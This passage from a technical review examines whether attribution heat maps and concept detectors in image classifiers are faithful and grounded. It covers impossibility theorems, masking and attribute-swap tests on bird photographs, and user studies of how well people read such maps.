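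Their theorem concerns one feature of one image and a small range of values around its current one. A person has two hypotheses about the score's behaviour in that range, such as "rises" and "falls", and uses any rule they like to choose between them from the feature's value in the map. The rule's sensitivity is its guaranteed probability of recognising one behaviour, whichever model in the family is the true one, and its specificity is the same guarantee for the other. The theorem states that

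$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin, with 0.5 for each. It holds under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its values add up to the difference in score between image and baseline.
- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get alone.
- The image space contains the small range, and the baseline includes values outside it, as a black image normally does.
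- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

A case with one input shows why. Let $x$ be the yellowness of the leg, with 0 for the grey leg of the baseline and 1 for the leg in the photograph, and compare two detectors:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both detectors score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph. Because there is only one input, completeness requires the leg to get the value 1 in both maps. Integrated Gradients confirms this, since the average slope is 1 for $f$ and $\int_0^1 (3 - 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$ for $g$. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is $+1$ and that of $g$ is $3 - 4 = -1$. If the leg is a little yellower, at $x = 1.1$, $f$ rises to 1.1 while $g$ falls to 0.88. The map for $g$ doesn't show that the detector responds most to a leg three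 quarters as yellow as the one in the photograph.

A value of zero is equally unreliable. The detector $x - x^2$ scores 0 at both ends, so the leg gets a value of zero, yet near the photograph the detector's score falls as fast as that of $g$. The general proof relies on the same freedom to keep the function's behaviour near the photograph while changing the function farther away until the total equals any chosen number.

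These guarantees concern the worst case, and training might never produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a proof and an experiment. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, they prove that a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at $x = 1$ between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the attributions to predict how the output would respond when one feature moved by up to a tenth of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method that averages over many combinations of present and absent features, performed close to chance in almost every case.

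On the three image datasets, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did no better, although the theorem doesn't apply to either method. The experiments treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per test. But people read heat maps by region, and changing an entire leg is very different from changing one pixel of it. The theorem extends to groups of features, but it is still unknown how often real concept detectors behave like $g$ when a whole part changes.

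Later papers have overstated the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both properties. It cannot, however, support certain conclusions.

Gradient methods can answer several narrower questions reliably. The plain gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. The change may have to be very small. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attacks that alter a photograph imperceptibly and leave the prediction almost unchanged, but produce a quite different gradient map. Integrated Gradients correctly describes how the score rose along its path from the baseline, so its value of 1 was right for both detectors.

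If the score is a linear function of the features, all the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. The concept scores of Jeon and colleagues are linear in the cells of the last feature map, but not in the pixels.

The remaining option is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the score changes no faster than the feature does, and someone wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5 per cent can move the score by more than 1 per cent. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten features at once. A photograph has far too many pixels for this, so anyone testing a detector directly has to choose a few regions to change beforehand.

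### A head detector and a wing detector with the same scores

Even a perfect map describes only the network it came from. Imagine a set of training photographs in which every bird with a wing bar, a pale stripe across the wing, also has a black cap, and no other bird has either. Write $h$ for the visible evidence of the cap and $w$ for that of the wing bar, each 0 or 1. Two detectors for "wing bar" are

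$$s_{\text{head}} = h, \qquad s_{\text{wing}} = w$$

On every training photograph $h = w$, so the scores can't distinguish the two detectors, as with the Two and the Four of Hearts, but their maps don't overlap. The head detector's gradient is 1 on the cap and 0 on the wing bar, and the wing detector's is the reverse. Integrated Gradients from a baseline with neither feature highlights the same regions. Both maps are completely faithful, but only the wing detector is grounded. Their scores would differ on a bird with a cap and no wing bar.

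If someone asks which part matters more for "wing bar" on these photographs, without saying which detector they mean, there is no correct answer. Caraker and colleagues turn this into a theorem about ranking features by importance. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- Stable: it is the same for every model obtained by retraining.
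- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with values adding up to a score.)

The theorem states that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if, for some pair of correlated features, one trained model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. The proof is short. A complete ranking must order the pair, say head above wing. For the wing detector, a stable ranking must keep that order but a faithful one must reverse it, so no ranking can satisfy all three requirements. The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

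Caraker and colleagues study a feature's overall importance across a dataset, not the heat map of one photograph. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the importance values, which brings reversals below 1 per cent and ranks interchangeable features as tied. For the bird detectors, the average would be half head and half wing. That is false of both detectors, though it might fairly describe what this training data tends to produce. Someone about to use the head detector needs that detector's own map, so stability is the property to give up when checking whether a particular detector is grounded. The drawback is that a reassuring map is no evidence about the next version of the model, even if the data and the code stay the same.

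The theorem does not apply if training always picks the same feature. Caraker and colleagues prove that both kinds of model must occur when the training procedure treats the correlated features symmetrically. That symmetry is unlikely for heads and wings, given the bias towards the bird's head that Saralajew and colleagues found. If every retrained "wing bar" detector used the cap, then "head above wing" would be a faithful, stable and complete ranking, and 25 detectors could produce matching maps while all ignoring the wing.

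## Testing the region by hiding, altering or restricting the image

Painting over the wing bar would lower the wing detector's score from 1 to 0 and leave the head detector's at 1, which would distinguish the two without a map. Real detectors rarely give such clear results, because the paint adds a pattern that was absent from the training photographs and most birds have several clues to the same attribute.

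### Changing everything but the part

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, built three measures on this idea. Two of them start from a concept's local region, the smallest set of pixels that is enough to tell whether the concept is present. For "yellow leg", that would be the leg. The locality leakage measure holds this region fixed and searches for the change to the rest of the picture that moves the concept score furthest:

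$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,=\,x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is the score, between 0 and 1, for concept $j$ in picture $x$, $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ is the local region, and $k$ is the number of concepts. The search uses gradients to choose how to change the picture, but the measure is based on the resulting changes in the network's score.

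Raman and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on generated pictures with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another, and every network reached perfect accuracy. Leakage was still at least 0.4 in every case, and above 0.9 for all the seven-layer networks. The researchers describe this as changing predictions by at least 40 per cent, which does not necessarily mean that 40 per cent of the answers flipped. An average of 0.4 could mean that every score fell from 0.95 to 0.55, which flips no answers at a threshold of 0.5, or that four scores in ten moved from one extreme to the other.

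The maximum covers every possible setting of the remaining pixels, including patterns that no camera would produce. Training on triangles and squares does little to constrain a network's scores for such patterns. Raman and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving far from the original picture. Leakage fell as the penalty grew, but they still found slightly altered pictures with leakage near 1. Leakage measures how much the other pixels could change a score, which may be far more than they change it in ordinary pictures.

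The masking measures stay closer to ordinary pictures. Relevant masking covers the concept's own region with a constant colour, and irrelevant masking covers the region of another concept that does not overlap with it:

$$\text{relevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\big|g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)\big|, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{j' \in S_j}\big|g_j(M_{j'}(x)) - g_j(x)\big|$$

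where $M_j(x)$ is the picture with concept $j$ covered and $S_j$ is the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of $j$. A grounded detector should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

On the triangles and squares, a seven-layer concept bottleneck model (CBM) had a relevant value of 0.500 and an irrelevant value of 0.052. A detector that depends only on its own shape would also have a relevant value of 0.500. With the shape covered, such a detector returns some fixed score $p$ whatever was underneath, so if triangles and squares are equally common, the average change is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Yet the same model had a leakage of 1.000, the worst possible value. On ordinary pictures its scores depend mostly on the right position, so a heat map that highlighted that position would be faithful, even though an unusual pattern elsewhere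 could easily change the score.

A concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, showed the reverse. Its leakage was lower, at 0.724, but its masking values were 0.380 and 0.355, so covering the wrong shape mattered almost as much as covering the right one. Raman and colleagues treat the lower leakage as an advantage and recommend such models, but the masking values are a reason to hesitate.

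### Black discs on birds

Raman and colleagues blacked out a disc around each part's marked position in CUB images. The disc's radius was 30 per cent of the image's width, and they left any pixels closer to another part unchanged. They ran the same test on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Model | CUB, relevant | CUB, irrelevant | COCO, relevant | COCO, irrelevant |
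|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The small size of these changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average includes concepts that are absent from the picture. Covering a leg that isn't yellow, for example, should leave the "yellow leg" score near zero. If a fifth of the concepts were present and each of their scores fell from 1 to 0 when its part disappeared, the average change would still be only 0.2.

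That objection doesn't explain why the two CUB columns are nearly equal. The irrelevant column shows that a disc over any part of the bird would cause almost all of the 0.113 change, so that figure on its own is weak evidence that the standard CBM uses the named part.

The disc may still disturb every detector so much that it obscures the effect of the missing part. A black disc on the belly could pass for black feathers and raise the score for "black belly", and the measure takes absolute values, so a rise counts the same as a fall. Raman and colleagues repeated the test with a disc in the average colour of the training images. The pattern was the same, and covering the belly changed the scores for the back and forehead about as much as those for the belly. This rules out the black colour as the cause, but a disc of any colour might still disturb all the detectors.

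They also enlarged the disc over the tail in steps, so that it spread over neighbouring parts, and tracked only tail scores that started at 75 per cent confidence or more. Even the largest disc changed these scores little. They suspect that the detectors predict the tail's colour from other parts, such as the chest, perhaps because some CUB photographs hide the tail and the detectors were still trained to match the label.

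A score that survives masking doesn't prove that the detector ignores the tail, however. If the tail and the chest are each sufficient, as with the beak and leg pixels under a score ceiling, covering either one changes nothing. Covering both would show that the score needs at least one of them. Raman and colleagues give a bound on how well other concepts can substitute for a missing one. Suppose there are $s$ clues, each of which points to the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and turns up in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures. Then some detector that uses only these clues has an error of at most

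$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With ten clues, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.3$, that is under 5 per cent. The second term holds only if the clues occur independently, which the attributes of a bird species seldom do. This dependence is not reassuring, because when attributes always occur together, one clue can be enough.

The third measure, locality intervention, avoids altered pictures altogether. It compares each picture with the other real pictures that have the same label for the concept, and records the largest difference in score:

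$$\text{intervention} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' :\, c_j(x') = c_j(x)} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

where $c_j(x)$ is the label. Training on more combinations of concepts lowered it, to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO once the training data contained half of the available combinations. That fits the playing-card results. But a low value is poor evidence of grounding. Take a detector that recognises every yellow-legged species by its head and scores those birds exactly 1 and all others 0. Its intervention value is zero, although the legs play no part. The real photographs in CUB almost never separate the legs from the species, so a natural-looking test needs birds that don't exist.

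### Swapping one attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds, each showing one of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A standard image generator given that request produced an ordinary blue jay. The team therefore generated two pictures at once from the same starting noise, one from the full request and one from an easier request, such as any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the program averaged the two pictures wherever they were similar. It averaged them less as they took shape, and discarded the second picture at the end.

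For each combination of species and attribute, the team generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model detected the new attribute with the most confidence. People then checked samples and threw out unreliable combinations. In a separate test, volunteers picked the new attribute 94.0 per cent of the time, so people can usually see it in the pictures.

| Model and labels | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the replaced one | Concept accuracy on real CUB photographs |
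|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent CBM, instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than random guessing would. Fifty per cent isn't a very good baseline, because most attributes are absent from most birds, and a detector that leans towards "absent" will miss the new attribute whichever part of the image it uses. A CBM with a separate network for each concept reported the new attribute 0.39 per cent of the time and never reported the one it replaced.

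Comparing the first two columns largely avoids this problem. The class-level CBMs reported the attribute that had been removed more often than the one now in the image. That result can come from inferring the attributes from the species, but not from a bias towards "absent". Better labels seem to help a little. With instance-level labels, the independent CBM reported the attribute now in the image slightly more often than the removed one. The joint CBM still reported the removed attribute more often, but by a smaller margin than before.

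The accuracies in the last column come from photographs, so some of the fall could be due to the switch to generated images. A detector can also respond to the yellow crown without reporting yellow. For example, its score for yellow might rise from 0.05 to only 0.4 because the rest of the bird is such strong evidence for blue.

*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) uses a test on the same pictures that avoids the threshold. A swap counts as followed if the score for the new value exceeds the score for the value that the species usually has. Each detector receives only one region of the body. The detectors followed 71.9 per cent of swaps outside the head but only 33.2 per cent of those on the head, where a comparison model, APN-lite, followed 57.3 per cent. Cutting away the rest of the bird evidently didn't help with the bill or the eye, presumably because what remains of the head still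 identifies the species.

Much of APN-lite's lead comes from eye colour, and the eye-colour results show why swaps need a control too. APN-lite ranked the new eye colour above the usual one on 77.5 per cent of the altered pictures, but it also did so on 65.8 per cent of real photographs of the same species, most of which show the usual colour. A good part of its success therefore came from a tendency to rank certain colours higher whatever the picture contained.

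### Failures that begin with the training pictures

Swapping features can expose a bad detector without explaining how it went wrong. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for causes in models made by adding concept detectors to a trained network. Developers usually train these detectors on pictures from another collection or on labels from a vision-language model. The team did not swap features. Part of their evidence comes from generated pictures of single objects with known shape, colour and texture, so they could check every concept score against the truth.

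They then predicted the object's class with two predictors, one that learned from the detectors' scores and one that applied the correct rule linking concepts to classes, such as "red, striped and square".

| Training material for the detectors | Concept accuracy on the target pictures | Class accuracy, learned predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
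| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Target pictures, a quarter of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Target pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Target pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was nearly perfect throughout, even when the scores didn't measure the concepts they were named after. With 36 classes, the 4 per cent in the last row is barely above guessing. The 85 per cent next to it is easier to reach than it sounds, because Grounding DINO, an object detector, seldom found these concepts, so "absent" is usually the right answer.

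Class accuracy can't reveal such failures because scores can be useful for classification even if they have no meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if a network's activations lie in a flat space of $m$ dimensions, $m$ scores along random directions are enough to reconstruct them exactly. A predictor can then recover the original activations from the scores and classify them. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, random directions did almost as well as the same number of named concepts.

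The third row shows that a detector can survive a great many wrong labels. What matters is how the errors are distributed. At the point where training on the faulty labels stops, the remaining pull towards a better detector is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\big]$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the label used, $c^*$ is the true one, $f(x)$ is the list of activations, and $\otimes$ multiplies every label error by every activation. Errors unrelated to the activations tend to cancel in the average. Errors that go along with some visual pattern, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, don't cancel, and the detector learns the pattern.

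Schmalwasser and colleagues derived this condition for machine-made labels, but it applies equally to CUB's class-level labels. A hidden leg gets the label "yellow" precisely when the rest of the bird looks like a yellow-legged species, so the error is systematic and tied to features the network can easily detect.

### Detectors limited to a small patch

Instead of altering the picture, one can build a detector whose score cannot depend on most of it. Saralajew and colleagues did this for CUB with BagNet-33, a convolutional network in which each position depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. They cropped the photographs around the bird and resized them to 224 by 224. For each concept $i$, the network turns every patch into a list of numbers $z_i(u,v)$, where $u$ and $v$ give the patch's position, and compares it with a learned list $p_i$. The best match becomes the concept score:

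$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\ \frac{z_i(u,v)\cdot p_i}{\lVert z_i(u,v)\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

Anyone can therefore trace a score exactly to the patch that produced it. The score would change only if that patch changed or another part of the photograph matched better.

Detectors agreed with the class-level labels less often when the network was restricted to small patches of the image. Agreement was 95.8 per cent with an ordinary ResNet-50, 90.4 with 33-pixel patches, 84.0 with 17-pixel patches and 76.2 with 9-pixel patches, which are too small to hold a whole shape or pattern. The concept scores lost information about the species much faster. A simple classifier given only those scores named the right species 72, 43, 32 and 16 per cent of the time, respectively. The best classifier given the instance-level labels themselves reached 37.5 per cent, so the ResNet-50 scores evidently contained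 a good deal of information about the species that the annotated attributes don't express. However, changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained the 33-pixel detectors twice, once with class-level labels and once with instance-level labels, and measured how often the winning patch lay within about 34 pixels of the named part.

| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
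|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

They counted only cases in which the concept was present, the part was visible and the detector had found the concept, so the locations all come from correct detections. Since the network and the list of concepts stayed the same, the difference between the columns comes from the labels.

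A random spot would fall within 34 pixels of a part in the middle of the picture about 7 per cent of the time. The class-level detectors for tails and legs did worse than that, which suggests that they consistently used something else. With instance-level labels, they did about as well as chance. Saralajew and colleagues think these parts are too small and too close to the edge for the coarse grid of patches.

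They conclude that detectors trained on class-level labels use the head in place of the body, wings and tail. A patch of the head often identifies the species, which determines all the class-level labels. The percentages show that the body detectors' patches miss the body, but not where they land instead. The direct evidence for the head is a small set of example patches, in which class-level detectors often chose heads even for concepts unrelated to the head. In a further test on concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, the class-level detectors' patches were closer to the right part 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Instance-level labels raised this to 56.9 per cent.

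The class-level patch detectors agreed with their own labels 90.4 per cent of the time, well above the 82 per cent agreement between the two kinds of label. When Saralajew and colleagues compared the same detectors with the instance-level labels, agreement dropped to 80.0 per cent. This is further evidence that even detectors that never receive more than a small patch rely on cues to the species. Body parts hidden from view, such as legs, account for only about a third of the disagreements between the two kinds of label, or about 6 per cent of all pairs. In the other two thirds, the annotator saw a feature that most birds of the species lacked, so the majority vote removed it from the class-level label.

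### Blurring the part

Identifying the winning patch doesn't show how much the score depends on it. If the best match is 0.80 on the left wing and the second best is 0.78 on the right, losing the left wing lowers the score by only 0.02. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also blurred the named part and compared the drop in score with the drops from blurring a random area and an unrelated part. They did this for the patch detectors and for a CEM with an ordinary ResNet-18, both trained on class-level labels. The last two columns are calculated from the differences they published.

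| Model | Range of the score | Drop, named part | Drop, random area | Drop, unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch detectors | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

Blurring an unrelated part of the bird lowered the patch detectors' concept scores nearly two thirds as much as blurring the right part. The detectors look well grounded when compared against blurring random areas, but that control is too easy because a random area often covers only background. The average also combines very different results for the head and the other parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of the concepts named after it by 0.135.

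The CEM's scores hardly changed, and the small changes were almost unrelated to the named part. The same blurring changed the species prediction in 19.4 per cent of cases, so the model as a whole depended on the blurred areas. The class predictor in a CEM receives the full list of numbers for each concept, and this model classified 76.9 per cent of species correctly, against 69.7 per cent for a classifier that had only the scores. A person watching the scores would often see the predicted species change without a change in the scores to explain it.

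Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the two rows, because the models differ in network, cropping, score range and the photographs tested. Rescaling the scores wouldn't make them comparable. The CEM's scores are probabilities, so a fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.982. This CEM's results need not contradict those of the CEM in the SUB test, which dropped the replaced attribute in most pictures. The two had clearly learned different things, since concept accuracy on ordinary photographs was 95 per cent for this CEM and 81 per cent for the one in the SUB test.

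### Confirming or overruling a heat map

If recolouring a bird's leg lowers the concept's score and recolouring an equally large area elsewhere on the bird does not, the result supports a map that highlights the leg. Edits can also support a map that highlights the wrong body part for the concept's name. In one example, the map for "grey forehead" highlighted the underside, and removing the head barely lowered the score.

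In other cases, the map highlights the right part, but removing that part barely changes the score. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the named parts in bird images, the earlier label-free CBM kept 87 per cent of its concept scores, although the highlighted area had included the named part for 65 per cent of the concepts. Even if all of the loss fell on those concepts and blacking out never raised a score, they would still have kept about 80 per cent of their scores. For a user who wants to know whether the score depends on the part, the edit takes precedence over the map. The map may still be accurate for the late layer it came from.

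It is also evidence against the map if changing a part that is dark on it lowers the score more than a similar change elsewhere does. Plain gradient maps often leave such parts dark when the score is close to its maximum.

High leakage is not a reason to reject a map, because a map of an ordinary picture describes only that picture. The seven-layer network that confused only highly unusual patterns had the worst possible leakage but nearly ideal masking values.

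An unchanged score requires the most follow-up. The tester should first check the logit, because it may have fallen while the probability stayed near 1, and then cover the leg and the head together. If the score falls only when both are covered, either one was enough to keep it high. The tester then needs an image of a bird with the head of one species and the legs of another to find out which part determines the score when the two conflict.

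## What people infer from looking at heat maps

If a map for "yellow leg" is bright on the legs and recolouring the legs lowers the score, a viewer can correctly conclude that the legs matter to this score in this photograph. The map does not show whether the detector would use the legs in another photograph, or whether the bird's legs really are yellow. The relative importance of two regions is also hard to judge by eye. If a caption takes up 5 per cent of a picture and each of its pixels has five times the value of a pixel elsewhere, the caption will be the most vivid part of the map but hold only about a fifth of the total value.

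### Captions under cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs), tested whether people could make this kind of comparison. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and printed a one-word caption at the bottom of each. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in three others they replaced it with a random word with a probability of up to 100 per cent. They trained a network on each set and then tested it on photographs without captions. If a network stayed accurate, they took it to rely on the object. All four networks relied more on the object than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied between networks.

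Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at maps from either the network with reliable captions or the one with random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map method (Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad). In each task they saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model, out of 10. They also rated their confidence, out of 5. The experiment used 60 photographs and 120 maps.

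The workers identified the more important of the two 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size over 300 tasks. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either did not differ significantly or were higher for the wrong answer. The share of "very confident" ratings was about the same for right and wrong answers. For cabs, workers who saw heat maps from the network with reliable captions thought the caption mattered more. Those who saw maps from the other network noticed no difference, although its captions had been useless in training.

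The maps were partly responsible for the wrong answers. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not, even though both were applied to the same photographs and network. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would do with maps known to be accurate.

The standard for judging answers correct also has a weakness. Accuracy on images without captions shows that a network can classify them from the object alone, but it might still rely on the caption when both are present. This is hardly a concern for the network trained with random captions, but it is for the other one. A better test would have used mismatched images, such as a photograph of a cab captioned "cucumber", to show which clue each network relied on.

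Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) make the result sound neater in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. They write that 52 per cent of users identified the right model, but the original figure is the percentage of answers that were correct. They also write that people almost always succeeded when given TCAV scores, which measure how often moving an image's activations along a CAV would raise the class score. The original paper compares the TCAV scores directly with the expected answer and reports no group of people who used the scores to judge.

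### A later version with a language model as judge

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) added a similar test in a later revision of *Visual-TCAV*. Instead of a caption, they used a tag (a coloured square with a letter in it) placed at random in the picture. To find out what each network relied on, they gave it photographs with the wrong letter, so that the tag conflicted with the object. For the judging, they used one network that was trained without tags and relied on the object, and another that was trained only on tagged photographs and relied on the tags for cucumbers and taxis.

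The judge was GPT-5, a language model that can also process images. It received 360 explanations, covering 60 photographs, two networks and three methods, and for each one had to name the more important clue or say that it couldn't tell.

| Explanation | Right for cucumbers | Right for taxis | Right overall | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.0% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 15.0% |
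| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 80.0% | 65.8% | 0% |

De Santis and colleagues counted "couldn't tell" as wrong. This scoring is harsh on Grad-CAM, since declining to read an unclear map is often sensible. When GPT-5 gave an answer from a Grad-CAM map, it was right 84 per cent of the time.

The top row covers more than heat maps. For Visual-TCAV, the judge saw a separate map for each clue, example images of the clue, and a number for how much the clue contributed to each class, so it could have answered by comparing the numbers. For the other two methods, it saw one map and no numbers. The test supports giving readers numbers as well as maps, but it doesn't show that Visual-TCAV's maps are easier to read.

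The result also does not show that GPT-5 can stand in for people, because nobody gave the same maps to both. GPT-5 scored 66 per cent on Integrated Gradients and the workers scored 52 per cent, but the pictures, clues and questions were all different. To justify the substitution, someone would have to check that GPT-5 and human readers make mistakes on the same maps. Until then, GPT-5's answers are best treated as a cheap first check on whether some reader can extract the information from a map.

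### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

In both of these tests, the question listed the two candidates. An engineer checking a new model usually has no such list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They planted shortcuts in the training images of some networks. A network counted as defective if adding the shortcut to new images switched its prediction to the intended class more than 85 per cent of the time.

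The participants judged classifiers of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group that the model might rely on a shortcut and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
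|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown. The SmoothGrad results are a little more encouraging. With or without the warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the defective model one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations did not rate it lower. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, but a median rating of 3 is not low enough to keep the model out of use. TCAV may have done better because it requires someone to name the suspected cue and test it directly.

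The same researchers also compared maps by computer, using the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a text tag, they measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map showing only the tag. Plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. For Integrated Gradients, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77. By this measure, a glowing tag is almost no evidence that the network used it. The gap was wider on X-rays of hands, at 0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients. Birchfield found no such false alarms with his white square, but he recorded only each map's highest point, which is a less sensitive measure than comparing whole maps.

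Some shortcuts hardly appear in the maps. When the cue was a blurred background, the similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays, and reading the maps more carefully would not make up for that.

### Right and wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering four kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they judged 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones to be correct. For everyday objects, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent.

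In another task, they saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each drawn for a different species, and had to pick the right species without seeing any names. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 26.4 per cent of the time when it had not. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

People did better when asked which species the network had chosen. They answered correctly 69.2 per cent of the time when the network's prediction was right and 53.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong. So people could learn something about the network's output from the maps, even when that output was wrong. But they could have judged by the strength or neatness of each map without learning anything about which part of the bird the network used.

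*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the prototypes' activation values. These objections mostly concern the studies of prototypes and apply less to the task of choosing between four maps.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps helped people better understand an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output on new images.

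### Newer studies

In the largest of the recent experiments, participants' accuracy was close to guessing. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, gave 455 participants 16 questions about heat maps made with LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that hides parts of the image. Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, while average confidence was 73 per cent. Participants gave a positive answer in 70 per cent of the cases that called for one and in 67 per cent of those that didn't, much like the *HIVE* participants with bird maps. The standard deviation of individual accuracy was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 12 expected from guessing on 16 questions, so there is no sign of a skilled minority.

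In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) report a much better result on a different task. ConEx finds concepts such as "yellow beak" with a language model and a segmentation program, then maps where each appears. Fifty-eight participants looked at images with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five concepts belonging to the same class, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They were right 72.1 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5 and 34.3 per cent with ACE and MCD, two earlier methods that discover concepts without naming them.

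People can often connect a highlighted patch with other examples of the same thing. This is useful for communicating about concepts, but it isn't evidence that people can find a detector's faults. Someone can match a highlighted beak to other examples of beaks whether or not the network's decision depends on the beak.

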